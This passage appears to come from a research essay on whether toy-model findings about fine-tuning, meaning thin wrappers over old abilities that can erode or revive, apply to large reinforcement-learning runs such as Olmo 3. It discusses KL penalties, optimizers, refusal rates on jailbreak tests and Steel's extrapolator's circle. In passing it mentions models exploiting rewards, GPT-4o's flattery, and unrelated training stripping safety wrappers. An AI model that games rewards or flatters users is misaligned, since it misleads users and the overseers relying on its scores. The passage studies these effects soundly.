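A model keeps using a shortcut only if the shortcut continues to produce good scores. In the grammar experiment, a coincidental pattern could appear throughout the dataset, whereas one in Olmo's mathematics problems would affect only 29% of its reinforcement learning prompts. Broad fine-tuning data should therefore make learned behaviour more general.

Adding domains doesn't rule out a shortcut within any of them, because a model can learn one shortcut for mathematics and another for chat, and use the prompt to choose between them. Variety within a domain matters more, and here Olmo's run also differed from the long runs Lambert describes, which make many passes over the same problems. At 64 prompts per step, 1,400 steps use about 90,000 prompts, fewer than the dataset contains, so the model has little opportunity to memorize individual answers.

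Some shortcuts come from the grader rather than the data. If one judge scores all the chat answers and favors a certain tone, that tone will raise scores on every chat topic, and more prompts would only reinforce it. GPT-4o's flattery shows how widely this kind of behavior can spread.

Broad training also protects old abilities, because a model that still has to write code, follow instructions and answer factual questions keeps using the representations those tasks require. This leaves fewer unused representations to erode, though the unused ones may be exactly those that developers wanted to suppress.

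Changes should be harder to localize in a frontier run, since a single run now makes many at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images. Each change might be small and local, but comparing the weights before and after training, as with Llama 2 and its chat version, shows only their sum. It would also be harder to undo one change while keeping the others. How fast an old behaviour returns should then depend on what the later training data contains. Training on a narrow set of examples could quickly revive one behaviour and leave the rest of post-training mostly in place.

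### Longer training

Longer training gives unused abilities more time to erode, but the learning rate matters more than the number of steps. If the inverse-square relation that Luo and colleagues found between learning rate and erosion time held for Olmo 3 7B Think, its supervised stage would have caused tens of thousands of times as much erosion as its reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning would have to run enormously longer to cause as much erosion without a higher learning rate. Erosion in the supervised stage could be considerable, and the toy runs at small learning rates provide little evidence about it.

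Whether the findings on localization and generality hold depends mainly on whether a long run builds a new mechanism. The string-rewriting models developed macro steps only after thousands of iterations. A mechanism that develops this way may generalize better than a shortcut, but there is no reason to expect it to be a thin layer over an old one. Retraining should revive old abilities more slowly once they begin to erode from disuse. Before then, extra training may only suppress the old behaviour more firmly, and a little retraining could still bring it back.

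The extended Olmo run shows that long reinforcement learning can also change behaviour it doesn't directly target. Its four domains didn't include safety, yet the longer training greatly increased refusals of harmful prompts. The table gives percentage scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Higher scores mean more refusals of harmful prompts in the first two rows and more compliance with harmless prompts in the third.

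| Test | After supervised training | After DPO | First release | Extended run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoAnythingNow jailbreaks | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

This is the opposite of the accident that Jain and colleagues warn about, in which unrelated training removes a safety wrapper. That may have happened on a small scale to the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose refusal rate on the DoAnythingNow jailbreaks fell from 82.9% to 75.2% during 450 steps of reinforcement learning. But the training wasn't necessarily unrelated to safety in either run, because the chat prompts may have included harmful requests and the judge may have rewarded refusals. We also can't tell from the scores whether the extended run strengthened an existing refusal mechanism or built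 another one.

### The KL penalty and the optimizer

Some settings unrelated to scale may matter more than model size. In both the grammar models and Yi-6B, changing only the learning rate could determine whether an old ability survived. No comparison between model sizes in the earlier experiments produced such a clear reversal.

These settings also change quickly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. For the Olmo 3 model of the same size, developers at the same institute removed the penalty and used a learning rate four times higher. Ettinger and colleagues found that this didn't destabilize training or lead the model to exploit the reward. The 7-billion-parameter version moved steadily further from its starting model during training.

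In theory, the KL penalty makes a suppressed answer easier to revive. Under the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, a reward difference of Δr changes the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(Δr/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two answers start out equally likely and training favours one as strongly as possible, the other still has a probability of about one in 22,000, so later reinforcement learning could occasionally sample it and reinforce it. Without the penalty, the objective sets no minimum on that probability.

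Neither Olmo 3 nor the supervised toy experiments used a KL penalty, so Olmo 3 is closer to them in this respect than InstructGPT is. The penalty would not have made the changes in the toy models more local, since it doesn't act on the weights.

The optimizer is another difference that could affect localization. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the developers pretrained most of the weights with Muon, which makes updates more even in size across the directions of a weight matrix. If they also used it in post-training, changes would probably spread more widely than with the plain gradient descent that Jain and colleagues used on compiled models. Running the same fine-tuning on a small model with each optimizer could settle this.

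### The extrapolator's circle

These differences alone don't settle whether a result carries over, because some of them may not matter. Animal experiments raise the same problem. To use rats as a guide to people, a researcher needs reason to think that a drug works by a similar mechanism in both. But a researcher who already knew the mechanism in people wouldn't need the rat experiment. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

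Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the model organism, then compares the model with the target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. Sometimes comparing a late stage is enough, if any important earlier difference would have to show up there. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer readily in rats and rarely in mice. Researchers can decide which animal is the better guide to humans without knowing the complete human mechanism. They can compare a few stages, such as how the liver processes the poison, where people resemble rats more closely.

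The extrapolator's circle applies to the finding that fine-tuning puts a wrapper around existing abilities. To know that a letter-counting transformer is a good model of a frontier system, we would apparently already have to know what post-training does inside the frontier system. Following Steel, we can instead divide the toy result into five stages: pretraining supplies an ability, a training signal rewards a different behaviour, the optimizer finds a change that produces that behaviour, the old computation survives or erodes, and later training brings it back.

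Toy-task fine-tuning and large-scale RLHF both train transformers with a residual stream by gradient descent, so comparing those parts would add little. They probably differ in how relevant the original ability is to the fine-tuning task, what signal the model learns from, how far the weights move, and whether the model continues to use the old ability. Researchers can compare each of these without a full account of the larger model.

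Shen and colleagues' language-model experiment shows how to isolate one difference. They took checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining and gave each the same supervised and reinforcement learning, so only the amount of pretraining varied. They didn't test for wrappers, but adding probes and reverse fine-tuning would show whether more pretraining makes an old ability more persistent. Ettinger and colleagues' checkpoints allow a similar comparison between training signals, although the data also changes between stages.

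Reverse fine-tuning is the natural check to run late in training, because damage to an ability at any earlier stage should make that ability slow to revive. But the control would have to be a model of the same size and pretraining with one ability left out. Training Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at market prices, most of it for pretraining. A matching control would cost nearly as much, and one for a frontier model would cost far more. The experiment is affordable at 1 billion parameters, so a well-controlled test of revival after realistic post-training probably has to begin at that size.

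A weakness of Steel's method is that researchers must know where differences are likely. Biologists can draw on common descent and a long record of comparing species, but the record for neural networks is short. Comparing the stages of the toy mechanism can also miss a way of computing the answer that exists only in the larger model. The grammar counter answers in a single token, while Olmo 3 Think can first write up to 32,768 tokens and store intermediate results in them. An ability that depends on these written steps might never satisfy a definition that looks for the answer in some layer's activations, and fine-tuning could disable it just by changing what the model writes.

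The strongest case for toy studies holds even if they don't closely resemble a frontier training run, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Jain and colleagues chose artificial tasks because it is unclear what abilities a language model has or what data it has seen. They could set both in their own models, and so find out which conditions produce a wrapper. They also cite Zhou and others, who used compiled transformers to form a hypothesis about when models can handle inputs longer than those in training, and then demonstrated it.

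The wrapper hypothesis makes some predictions about specific stages of a real run. If small weight changes favour thin, removable additions, the changes from Olmo's reinforcement learning should be easier to localize and reverse than those from its supervised training. Researchers could test this by restoring a few components at a time from the previous checkpoint and measuring how much of the earlier behaviour returns. They would need to compare cases where the two stages changed behaviour by similar amounts, since a smaller change is easier to undo. If restoring a few components failed to bring back the earlier behaviour even after reinforcement learning, which can move the weights very little, that would cast serious doubt on the localization claim for larger models too.
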